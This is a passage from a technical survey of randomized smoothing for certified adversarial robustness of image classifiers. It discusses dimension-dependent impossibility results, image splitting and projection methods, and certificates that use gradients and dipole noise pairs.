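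Blum and colleagues also say that independent noise must be heavy-tailed to give ℓ∞ robustness. This seems too strong. The noise must be large, but by their own calculation Gaussian noise, which is not heavy-tailed, meets the requirement when σ is large enough.

### A limit that includes accuracy

Very large noise makes g trivially robust because g becomes nearly constant. Yang and colleagues account for this in their theorem by requiring some accuracy as well as robustness. The theorem covers any noise distribution, including one that varies arbitrarily from input to input.

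They call a smoothing method useful if it meets two conditions, both measured in the same norm:

- **Robustness:** if a class has a probability of at least 1/2 + m at x, it still has at least 1/2 at every point within distance r of x.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has class probabilities at the two inputs that differ by at least a.

The accuracy condition fixes the scale of the noise and the radius. Without it, one could double both and claim an improvement. With colour values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ distance of 1 means that at least one value changes by its full range.

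The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input x to the distribution of its noisy copies, and measures the distance between distributions by total variation. The two conditions then mean that nearby inputs map to nearby distributions and distant inputs to distant ones. So the theorem reduces to the geometric question of how well total variation distances between distributions can reproduce ℓp distances between inputs.

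The cotype-2 constant, C₂, gives the answer. It measures how far the length of a sum of vectors with random plus or minus signs can fall short of the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. In Euclidean space, d perpendicular vectors of length 1 always have a sum of length √d, so there is no shortfall. In ℓ∞, the d vectors that each change a single colour value by 1 also have length 1. Their signed sum changes every value by 1, so it has length 1 too, which is short by a factor of √d. In ℓp, the same vectors fall short by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p).

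The space of distributions has no such shortfall beyond a constant, however many vectors one adds. Any map from ℓ∞ into it must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d. Yang and colleagues make this precise with results from the theory of metric embeddings, which turn the map into a linear one and then compare the two values of C₂. They find constants c and K such that, whenever m/a < c,

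r ≤ K (m/a)^(1/4) / C₂.

This limits r to a constant multiple of min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)) for the ℓp norms. This bound falls as 1/√d for ℓ∞ and stays constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor under these conditions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that no smoothing technique based only on class probabilities can certify useful ℓ∞ robustness at larger radii, but their theorem is narrower. The proof requires m/a to be at most 1/162, and a cannot exceed 1, so m is at most 0.0062. The theorem therefore limits the radius only when p_A is about 0.506 or less, whereas useful certificates usually have a p_A well above 0.9. A better proof might remove this restriction, but until then Kumar and colleagues give the stronger limit for confident predictions, at least when the noise is independent.

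The accuracy condition is also stricter than it looks. It applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1, and in the ℓ∞ norm this includes two photographs that differ in a single colour value, which a classifier that sorts frogs from trucks has no need to tell apart. Yang and colleagues call the condition very mild because it allows any base classifier that separates the two inputs.

With Gaussian noise of σ = 18 on images of ImageNet's size, the total variation distance between the noisy distributions of two images is only 0.02 if the images differ by 1 in a single value. If they differ by 0.25 in every value, the distance is 0.99. This noise violates the accuracy condition, yet it leaves a broad difference between two images almost perfectly detectable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that erases single-pixel differences and preserves the ones that matter for the class.

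Yang and colleagues suggest getting around their result by looking for methods that treat many classes together, since the proof is for two classes, or by collecting more information about f than its class probabilities. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes that measuring f under a second noise distribution can give an ℓ2 radius of order √d, which converts to a constant ℓ∞ radius.

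### A certificate that fails as p grows

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, also reaches a negative conclusion, but does so by extending the divergence argument of Li and colleagues to other ℓp norms. The certificate uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the noise is generalized Gaussian with shape parameter q equal to p.

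For ℓ4 and b = 1, the condition for g's answer to stay the same is

‖δ‖₄⁴ + 2.03‖δ‖₂² ≤ −ln(2√(p_A p_B) + 1 − p_A − p_B).

The ℓ2 term limits the guaranteed ℓ4 radius, because a perturbation with a small ℓ4 norm can have a much larger ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.99, the condition guarantees an ℓ4 radius of 0.12, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.18 by the simple conversion. Hayes reports larger ℓ4 radii, but requires the ℓ2 norm to stay below the same number. Since the ℓ4 norm never exceeds the ℓ2 norm, those radii are ℓ2 guarantees.

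As p increases, the coefficients in the condition grow without limit and the certified radius goes to zero. Hayes concludes that smoothing cannot certify meaningful radii for large p, but the result applies to only one certificate. With q = p, the noise approaches a uniform distribution on a cube as p grows, and the KL divergence between that distribution and a shifted copy is infinite, however small the shift. At any fixed d, Gaussian noise still certifies a radius of at least R/√d for every p, so the largest radius that smoothing can certify does not go to zero.

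### Whether large noise means low accuracy

The four results differ in what they limit and in what they assume.

| Result | Noise it covers | What it limits | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in each coordinate, finite variance | The ℓp radius for a given σ and p_A | The certificate uses only the top two class probabilities |
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution that is the same for every input | The noise variance needed for a given ℓp radius | The guarantee holds for every base classifier |
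| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, even if it varies with the input | The ℓp radius at a p_A just above one half | Two classes, and all inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable |
| Hayes | Generalized Gaussian with q = p | The radius from one KL-based certificate | None that would extend it to other certificates |

Yang and colleagues object that a bound on the size of the noise, like that of Blum and colleagues, is only indirect evidence that ℓ∞ certification is hard. Such a bound shows that the noise must be large in each coordinate, but not that a classifier must fail under that much noise.

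The objection is correct, and Cohen et al. had already explained why large noise might be harmless. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 version and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. So if a network can classify the small image at noise level σ, it should be able to classify the large one at 4σ. The noise level can then grow like √d, the rate needed to keep the ℓ∞ radius constant.

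Experiments with resized images support this argument. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy were similar at all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues instead shrank the images to 16 and 8 pixels across and kept σ fixed at 0.12. The larger images had larger certified radii, even for p above 2, because p_A rose enough to outweigh the effect of the extra dimensions.

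Enlarging a small picture adds pixels but no new detail, whereas in practice people use high resolution for tasks that need the detail. Kumar and colleagues therefore also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The median ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the certified radii for p above 2 fell almost as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

ImageNet has 49 times as many values per image as CIFAR-10, so it needs seven times the noise for the same ℓ∞ radius at the same p_A. Matching the radius of a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 would take σ = 3.5, but the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had already lost much of their accuracy by σ = 1. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Still, it shows that, at least for those networks, natural images at this resolution are not redundant enough to remain accurately classifiable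 under the noise that ℓ∞ certification requires.

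## Whether the dimension limit holds for ℓ2 perturbations

The certified ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) doesn't contain the dimension d. Kumar and colleagues divide their limit for independent noise by d^(1/2 − 1/p), which equals 1 at p = 2. Yet in *Completing the Picture* (2021), Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues prove two upper limits on the certified ℓ2 radius, both with a factor of 1/√d. These limits apply to all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin, including Gaussian ones.

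These results are compatible because the factor of 1/√d multiplies the length of the noise vector. For Gaussian noise this length is about σ√d, so d cancels.

### Two limits with a factor of 1/√d

Let L be the radius of the ball around x that contains a noisy copy of x with probability p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷), which is almost exactly p_A. The first limit on the certified ℓ2 radius is

5L/√d.

Like the earlier impossibility proofs, this one builds a base classifier that has the measured p_A and fails under a small shift. Take the ball of radius L and cut off a cap with a flat boundary at distance 5L/√d from the centre. In high dimension, a vector of length L typically extends only about L/√d in any one direction, so the cap lies about five standard deviations out and contains less than one two-millionth of the ball's probability. If the noise favours some directions, an averaging argument shows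 that at least one direction has a cap this small. Let f return A on the rest of the ball and B everywhere else. Then f returns A with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x.

If the input is shifted towards the cap by slightly more than 5L/√d, the centre of the noise lies beyond the flat boundary. Since the noise is symmetric, at least half of the noisy copies also land beyond it, where f returns B, so A no longer has a majority. The proof would also work if f returned A everywhere on the near side of the boundary, so the bad classifier is in effect the half-space again.

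The second limit is 5R_x/√d, where R_x is a radius that depends on the input as well as the noise. The bad classifier for this limit returns A on two pieces of this kind instead of one. Wu and colleagues evaluated the limit on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained on noisy images, and describe the gap between the limit and the certified radius as small. This is evidence that the limit on certificates is sharp.

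### Radius relative to the length of the noise

The table gives the first limit for Gaussian noise at two image sizes. The limit is calculated from the chi-square distribution of the squared noise length, and all radii are in units of σ.

| p_A | Gaussian certificate | First limit, d = 3,072 | First limit, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 5.02 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.08 | 5.01 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 5.15 | 5.02 |
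| 0.999 | 3.09 | 5.20 | 5.03 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 5.24 | 5.03 |

The limit is about 5σ at both image sizes, although d is 49 times larger in the last column. It also barely depends on p_A, so it is a poor guide to the certified radius of images with an uncertain vote. At p_A = 0.9, it is four times the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved to be the best possible.

The certified radius shrinks with dimension only relative to the length of the noise. It is at most about 9% of that length for the frog image and 1.3% for an ImageNet image.

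Several later papers describe the result as if the radius itself had to shrink. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* summarises this line of research as showing that, for a given noise distribution, the largest certifiable radius vanishes as the dimension grows. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write that the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d. The limit falls in their graph and in the one by Wu and colleagues, but both graphs set σ = 1/√d. This cuts σ from 0.018 at CIFAR-10's dimension to 0.0026 at ImageNet's, and the certificate σΦ⁻¹(p_A) falls in the same proportion. With σ fixed at 0.25, neither the certificate nor the limit would fall noticeably.

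The result still rules something out. For a given σ and p_A, no symmetric noise with finite variance can certify an ℓ2 radius that keeps growing with d. A short argument shows this directly. Let σ² be the average variance per coordinate. Then in at least one direction the noise has a variance of at most σ². Take a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to that direction, and apply Chebyshev's inequality as in the proof for independent noise. The largest certifiable ℓ2 radius is then

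σ / √(2(1 − p_A)),

which is the limit of Kumar and colleagues at p = 2. The coordinates of the noise no longer have to be independent.

For ℓp perturbations with p above 2, Wu and colleagues give a version of the bound for spherically symmetric noise, with d^(1 − 1/p) in place of √d. For Gaussian noise, this bound again reduces to about 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

### Why higher resolution allows more noise

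Even a constant ℓ2 radius may seem disappointing for large images. If two images differ by 0.25 in every colour value, the ℓ2 distance between them is 13.9 at CIFAR-10's size and 97 at ImageNet's, so a radius of 1 covers a much smaller share of the distance at ImageNet's size. Cohen and colleagues raise this worry and answer it with the block-averaging argument from the previous section that larger images tolerate a larger σ. They illustrate it with a photograph of a hummingbird under noise with σ = 0.5, in which the bird is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

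They also prove a precise version. Any smoothed classifier for small images, with base classifier f′ and noise scale σ′, can be adapted to images with twice as many pixels in each direction by adding noise of scale 2σ′, averaging every 2 × 2 block and passing the result to f′. The top-class probability is the same as on the corresponding small image and the noise scale is twice as large, so the certified ℓ2 radius doubles.

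Repeating the step makes the radius grow like √d. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' limits because the noise vector grows faster, in proportion to d.

But the gain is smaller than it seems, because this growth in the ℓ2 radius only keeps the implied ℓ∞ radius constant. The larger ℓ2 radius helps against changes that are confined to a few pixels or cancel out within a block, such as a fine checkerboard pattern.

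The first of the argument's two conditions is that the averaged image still shows the class. Real photographs may not be redundant enough for this, as the comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet suggested.

The second condition is that the network averages out the noise. The proof builds this averaging in, but a trained network may not learn it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures and measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained networks. It lists twelve pairs of vision transformers that differ in input resolution, and the higher-resolution network lost more accuracy in all twelve. In one pair, the noise reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 60.9% at 224 × 224 and from 84.2% to 54.9% at 384 × 384.

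This evidence is only suggestive for smoothing, because smoothing normally uses networks trained on noise. It also matters whether the noise is added before or after an image is resized, since shrinking a noisy image removes some of the noise. But Kim and colleagues also trained their own networks and found that early averaging helps. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, accuracy under noise was 43.1% when the first pooling layer, which merges neighbouring values, took their average and 27.3% when it took their maximum.

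### Splitting an image in two

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) found plenty of theory about the effect of dimension but little work on reducing that effect. Two methods try to reduce it by adding the noise in fewer dimensions.

Xia and colleagues split the image into two sub-images. The two pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block go to the first sub-image, and the other two go to the second. Each sub-image has its own base classifier and Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier adds the two sets of class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. (This method is unrelated to the *Dual Randomized Smoothing* of Sun, Mao and Vechev.)

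Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of class A on the two sub-images. Class A is certain to win if p₁ + p₂ is above 1. The attacker's perturbation also splits into two parts, δ₁ and δ₂. By the usual half-space argument, A's two probabilities after the attack are at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ₁‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − ‖δ₂‖/σ).

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, these add up to more than 1 exactly when the two arguments of Φ add up to more than 0. The attacker therefore needs

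‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The cheapest way to reach a given sum is to divide it equally, which gives a total ℓ2 norm of the sum divided by √2. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both probabilities equal p_A, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one. With 100,000 copies per sub-image, the sampling ceiling rises by the same factor, from 3.81σ to 5.39σ.

Splitting the image in two improves the radius by a constant factor but does not change how it depends on d. Xia and colleagues present the improvement as a slower decline with dimension, at a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-images with m and n values. With an even split, m and n are both d/2, so this rate is a constant divided by √d. For Gaussian noise, their limit is about 7.1σ in any dimension, compared with 5σ without the split.

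The extra factor of √2 allows a smaller σ for the same radius. The table compares ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 with the split method at σ = 0.18 and 0.36. Each figure is the better result from the two noise scales.

| Images | Training | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | Ordinary | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
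| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | Split | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | Ordinary | 75.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | Split | 77.8% | 59.2% | 37.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | Ordinary | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | Split | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | Ordinary | 64.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
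| ImageNet | Consistency | Split | 69.2% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% |

The gains are largest at small radii and nearly vanish at a radius of 1.5. The ImageNet figures come from 500 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

It's not obvious why the split should help. If every pixel had an identical neighbour, a network that saw the whole image at σ = 0.25 could average each pair and get the same half-size image at σ = 0.18. The certified radius would then be the same with or without the split. The gains may therefore come mostly from how well the trained networks use noisy pixels.

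Xia and colleagues report a larger gain, from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, when a diffusion model removes the noise first. However, they recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising, so each classifier's input depends on both halves of the image, while the proof requires it to depend on only one. Their justification, that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, is an assumption about attacks, so the theorem does not support these certificates.

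On ImageNet with noisy training, the reported certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0% for ordinary smoothing and 21.0% for the split method. Ordinary smoothing gets 0% only because finite sampling keeps the largest certifiable radius below 2.0 when σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, it had already certified 19% at radius 2.0.

### Projecting onto fewer dimensions

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) discard most directions of the input space before adding noise. They keep the k directions in which the training images vary most (the top principal components) and describe each input by its k coordinates along them. They add Gaussian noise to these coordinates, turn the result back into an image, and classify it.

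Write U for the d × k matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. If the ordinary theorem certifies a radius R in the k-dimensional space, then g's answer is safe against every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ < R.

This region is a cylinder with radius R along the k directions the method keeps, and it extends without limit along the d − k directions it discards. The block averaging of Cohen and colleagues is a special case in which k = d/4 and each direction covers one block, so their certificate also holds on a cylinder.

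The proof assumes nothing about the images and holds for any fixed set of perpendicular directions. But accuracy depends on the discarded directions containing little information about the class. Pfrommer and colleagues used k = 450 for CIFAR-10 and k = 150 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 91.4% on SVHN.

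They measure the gain by volume, since a cylinder has no single radius. A fixed ℓ2 radius gives a ball whose volume shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. For the cylinder, they count only the part inside the cube of possible images and prove that its volume is at least

(π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1)) · R^k · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − k).

The first two factors multiply to give the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The last factor is a lower bound on the size of the slice of the cube that extends along the discarded directions. This bound uses a 1979 theorem that any slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1. The number t measures how far the slice through x is from the centre, and the bound holds only if R + t is at most 1/2.

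| Images | Median volume, ordinary | Median volume, projected | Radius of a ball with that volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 0.50 ordinary, 1.24 projected |
| SVHN | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ | 0.54 ordinary, 4.1 projected |

An improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 is a factor of only about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. The last column gives this per-dimension factor, calculated from the volumes. The volume bound is also a poor guide to R, because for k = 450 it is largest at a radius of at most 0.073, and certifying a larger R doesn't increase it.

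The projection also does not enlarge the ℓ2 radius in the directions that it keeps. Pfrommer and colleagues found that R was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing, and an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the kept directions. The ℓ∞ radius probably improves little either, because brightening a picture uniformly changes every value by the same amount, and overall brightness is usually among the directions in which photographs vary most.

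The added protection is nevertheless real. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, trained on noisy images, using only directions in which the data hardly vary. When allowed to change each value by roughly four times as much, these attacks were about as successful as unrestricted ones, and people could still easily recognise the altered pictures. A classifier that discards those directions is immune to such attacks. This has not been tested on ImageNet, because calculating t needed more memory than the researchers had.

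### What the impossibility results assume

With one exception, the impossibility results assume that the base classifier can be any function, that the certificate uses only the label probabilities at the input, and that the noise added to every input comes from the same distribution. Using a larger σ on larger images violates none of these assumptions, since the ℓ2 limits grow in proportion to σ.

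The first premise doesn't hold for projection and splitting. Each impossibility proof needs a particular bad classifier, usually one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. A projected classifier's boundary can't depend on a discarded direction, and if a classifier takes only half of the pixels as input, its boundary can't depend on the other half. The premise also doesn't hold for networks whose scores cannot change quickly, like those of Dhar and colleagues.

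Certificates that use derivatives of the class probabilities, or a second noise distribution, drop the second premise. They leave f unrestricted but use more measurements of it, which can show that f is not the half-space. Li and colleagues use a second noise distribution.

Data-dependent smoothing drops the third premise by letting the noise vary with the input. The theorem of Yang and colleagues, the exception mentioned above, already allows for such noise. Súkeník et al. (2021) also show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that dimension limits this approach in another way, because σ has to change more slowly from one input to the next as the dimension grows.

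## What derivatives of the smoothed probabilities add

At p_A = 0.9, the certified radius stops at 1.28σ because f might be the half-space. One more measurement can show that it isn't. As before, let v(z) be the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of z. The gradient of v at x is the vector of its slopes along every coordinate, and its length G is the steepest slope in any direction. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the half-space has the largest possible G,

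φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. At p_A = 0.9 this is 0.18/σ. If the measured G is smaller, f is not the half-space, and the true robust radius must be larger than 1.28σ.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) turned this observation into the same certificate at about the same time, but they name it differently. Mohapatra and colleagues go by the order of the derivatives that the certificate uses, so p_A is zeroth-order information and the gradient is first-order. Levine and colleagues go by the order of the derivative that the proof bounds. They call the ordinary certificate first-order because it limits the slope of v, and the new one second-order because it starts from a known slope and limits how fast that slope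 can change. The name "gradient certificate" avoids the confusion.

### The worst case becomes a slab

Measure everything along the attack in units of σ. Let r = ‖δ‖/σ be the length of the attack, let t be the position of a noisy copy along it, and let h(t) be the share of copies at position t that f labels A. For noisy copies of x, t has a standard normal distribution, and three averages over it matter:

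- the average of h(t) is A's vote at x, which is p_A;
- the average of t·h(t) is σ times the slope of v along the attack, which is at worst −σG;
- the average of h(t)·exp(rt − r²/2) is A's vote at x + δ, which the worst-case classifier makes as small as possible.

With only the first constraint, the Neyman–Pearson lemma assigns points to A wherever the density ratio exp(rt − r²/2) is below a constant. The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma handles two constraints by replacing the constant with a straight line. The worst case has h(t) = 1 wherever

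exp(rt − r²/2) ≤ a + bt,

and h(t) = 0 elsewhere, with a and b chosen to match p_A and G.

To prove this, let k(t) be any other rule that matches the same two measurements. Then (k − h)·(exp(rt − r²/2) − a − bt) is never negative, because h is 1 where the second factor is negative and 0 where it is positive. Its average is therefore also nonnegative. The terms with a and b cancel because h and k have the same two averages, so A's vote at x + δ is at least as large under k as under h.

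An exponential curve and a straight line cross at most twice, and the line is on top between the crossings. So f returns A on a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries, and B on both sides of it. If the boundaries are at w₂ and w₁, with w₁ on the side the attack moves towards, then

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG,

and the certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

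When G has its largest possible value, w₂ goes to minus infinity and the slab becomes the half-space again. If G is smaller, some of B's probability must lie on the side of x opposite the attack, which leaves less on the side the attack moves toward. At p_A = 0.9 with G at half its maximum, B's 10% splits into 7.6% on the attack's side and 2.4% on the other, and the radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.43σ.

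### The largest possible gain

The certificate improves most when G is zero. The slab is then centred on x, with half of B's votes on each side. The attack runs into only (1 − p_A)/2 of them, so the radius is close to

σΦ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2).

It is slightly smaller than this, because the copies that land beyond the far boundary also count for B. The table gives exact solutions.

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius if the gradient is zero | Gain |
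|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.22σ | 0.19σ |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 0.43σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 0.43σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 0.36σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 3.98σ | 0.17σ |

The gain peaks at about 0.46σ, near p_A = 0.68. It makes the radius several times larger for images close to a tie, but only 4% larger at the sampling ceiling.

Levine and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight. For every possible pair of p_A and G, the slab is an actual classifier that fails just outside the certified radius, so no method that uses only these two numbers can certify a larger ℓ2 radius.

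A zero gradient gives little information because it only shows that the noisy samples classified as B balance around x. They might surround x on all sides, or they might lie in two regions on opposite sides, with a slab classified as A between them. The classifier that returns A inside a ball has a zero gradient at the centre by symmetry. At p_A = 0.99 and the frog's dimension, its true robust radius is 13.6σ, but the gradient certificate gives 2.58σ because it must also hold for the slab.

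Second derivatives would distinguish the slab from the ball. At the centre of the slab, v curves downwards in the direction of the attack at a rate of 0.075/σ². At the centre of the ball, the rate is about a hundredth of that in every direction, because B's votes are spread over 3,072 dimensions.

### What all the derivatives together determine

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of v around any point converges to v everywhere. The full set of derivatives of v at x therefore determines v at every other point, including exactly where A loses its majority.

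This holds even though f itself jumps between classes. The function v is f averaged against a Gaussian density, so each derivative of v is f averaged against a derivative of that density, and f never has to be differentiable. These averages also cannot grow too fast. At a distance of r noise scales from x, the k-th term of the series along a straight line is at most

r^k/√(k!)

in size. The factorial eventually wins for any r, so the series converges.

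Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results for ℓ∞, or any extension of them, cannot hold for certificates that use higher-order information. This is true of certificates that use all the derivatives, but not of those that use only the gradient. If G is zero, the slab can face in any direction, including the one in which every colour value changes by the same amount. The ℓ∞ radius is then at most σΦ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)/√d, which still includes the factor of √d.

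The bound on the terms also suggests how many derivatives it would take to approach the ideal. The bound first drops below 0.01 at the eighth derivative for points one noise scale from x, and at the fiftieth for points four noise scales away. Even the second derivative of v for the frog has over nine million entries.

### Gains in other norms

A small gradient helps certify a larger ℓ2 radius. For other norms, a large gradient can also help, because it shows the direction in which p_A falls fastest. Mohapatra and colleagues show that using the gradient as well as p_A expands the certified region from a ball around x to a larger convex region, which extends furthest in the direction of the gradient, where p_A increases, and least far in the opposite direction.

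In the extreme case of a linear classifier, the gradient has the maximum length possible for the given p_A. Only a half-space can produce that length, so p_A and the gradient together identify f, and the certified region becomes the entire half-space on x's side of the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at distance m and depends on a single colour value of the frog. The certificate that uses p_A alone gives an ℓ∞ radius of m/√3,072, or about m/55. Adding the gradient raises this to m, the true radius. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, the gradient can't improve the certificate, because the true ℓ∞ radius is also m/√3,072.

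Convexity simplifies the calculation. An ℓ1 ball is the smallest convex set that contains its 2d corners, each of which changes one coordinate, so it is enough to check the corner whose direction is closest to opposite the gradient. This check requires only the gradient's ℓ2 length and its largest absolute entry. An ℓ∞ ball works the same way, but uses the sum of the absolute entries instead of the largest one.

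Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. They report the results as curves:

- **ℓ2:** a marginal improvement on both datasets.
- **ℓ2, with changes to the red channel only:** a significant improvement.
- **ℓ1:** a significant improvement, though certified accuracy stayed below what uniform noise achieves.
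- **ℓ∞:** a small improvement on CIFAR-10, which took four million copies per image.

Li and colleagues, who developed the rival approach of measuring f under a second noise distribution, compared the published ℓ2 curves with the ordinary certificate and also judged the gains small, especially on ImageNet, despite the excessive number of samples. The gradient method is more attractive for someone who wants one classifier with guarantees in several norms, since uniform noise does poorly for ℓ2 and Gaussian noise without the gradient does poorly for ℓ1.

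### The cost of measuring a gradient

All of these gains depend on knowing the gradient, which takes many samples to estimate. Backpropagating through the network, the usual method, fails here because f returns a hard label, which has no useful slope. Levine and colleagues point out that switching to smooth scores would not be enough either. If a score rises from 0 to 1 across a very thin region, most samples fall outside it, where the slope is zero.

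The alternative estimates the gradient of v from labels alone. It multiplies each noise vector ε by 1 if f returns A on x + ε and by 0 otherwise, averages the results, and divides by σ². The estimate converges to the gradient, but slowly, because each noise vector has length σ√d and the signal is far shorter. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of noisy copies needed for a useful estimate of the whole vector at 10 billion for a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, these would take 17 days and about 35 years.

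The ℓ2 certificate needs only an upper bound on the length G. Both papers estimate G² from dot products of independent noise vectors, so the noise cancels on average, but with very different efficiency. Levine and colleagues split the copies into pairs and average one dot product per pair. The number of copies they need for a given error margin is proportional to d. For the frog at p_A = 0.9, the margin takes almost 800 million copies to shrink to 0.031, the largest possible value of (σG)². With fewer copies, the estimate can't rule out any possible value of G.

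Mohapatra and colleagues average the vectors within each half of the sample and take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every vector in one half with every vector in the other, and the number of copies needed grows only like √d. With 200,000 copies, the margin on (σG)² is about 0.0012.

Even so, the bound is useful only for images the classifier is uncertain about. By their formula, if the true gradient is zero and the error allowance is 0.0005, 200,000 copies show only that σG is below about 0.042. At p_A = 0.9, this bound is well under the maximum of 0.18 and allows a radius of up to 1.53σ. Once p_A exceeds about 0.98, the half-space itself has a σG below 0.042, so the measurement cannot rule it out. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, too, most of the improvement came at small radii. Simulating larger samples extended it somewhat, but not to the largest radii.

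The gradient also cannot raise the sampling ceiling, for the same reason that a rule based only on the votes cannot. If f is a half-space with p_A just above 0.99993, a certificate that returned 3.98σ whenever all 100,000 labels agreed would be wrong more often than the allowed 0.1%. The last row of the table above is therefore unattainable for anyone who must estimate the gradient from those same labels.

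### Pairs of opposite noise vectors

Levine and colleagues tested their gradient certificate on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, so d was only 49. The certificate gave no significant gain with fewer than ten million copies. They therefore looked for a measurement that needs fewer copies and shows whether B's votes lie on more than one side of x.

Their answer is Gaussian dipole smoothing. Whenever the procedure runs f on x + ε, it also runs f on x − ε. Let q be the probability that f returns B on both. Two opposite points can't both lie in the path of the same attack, so at most half of these doubly-B copies can be ahead of it. The worst-case classifier puts a share of q/2 behind x and the rest of B's votes, 1 − p_A − q/2, ahead. The certified radius is therefore close to

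σΦ⁻¹(p_A + q/2).

For a half-space, q = 0 because x + ε and x − ε cannot both lie beyond its boundary, so the radius is the ordinary one. For the ball, the two points are equally far from the centre, so they always get the same label. Therefore q = 1 − p_A, and the radius is the same as for a zero gradient. An intermediate value, q = 0.05 with p_A = 0.9, gives a radius of 1.44σ.

Because q is a probability, the number of copies needed to estimate it doesn't depend on d. But n runs of the network give only n/2 independent pairs, and the procedure has to bound two probabilities with the error allowance it previously used for one.

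When all the copies agree, these effects almost cancel. With half as many independent draws, B could have about twice the share of the pairs, but by the dipole argument only half of that share can help the attack. Because the error allowance is also stricter, dipole smoothing lowers the sampling ceiling very slightly. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 runs, the largest radius falls from 1.91 to 1.89.

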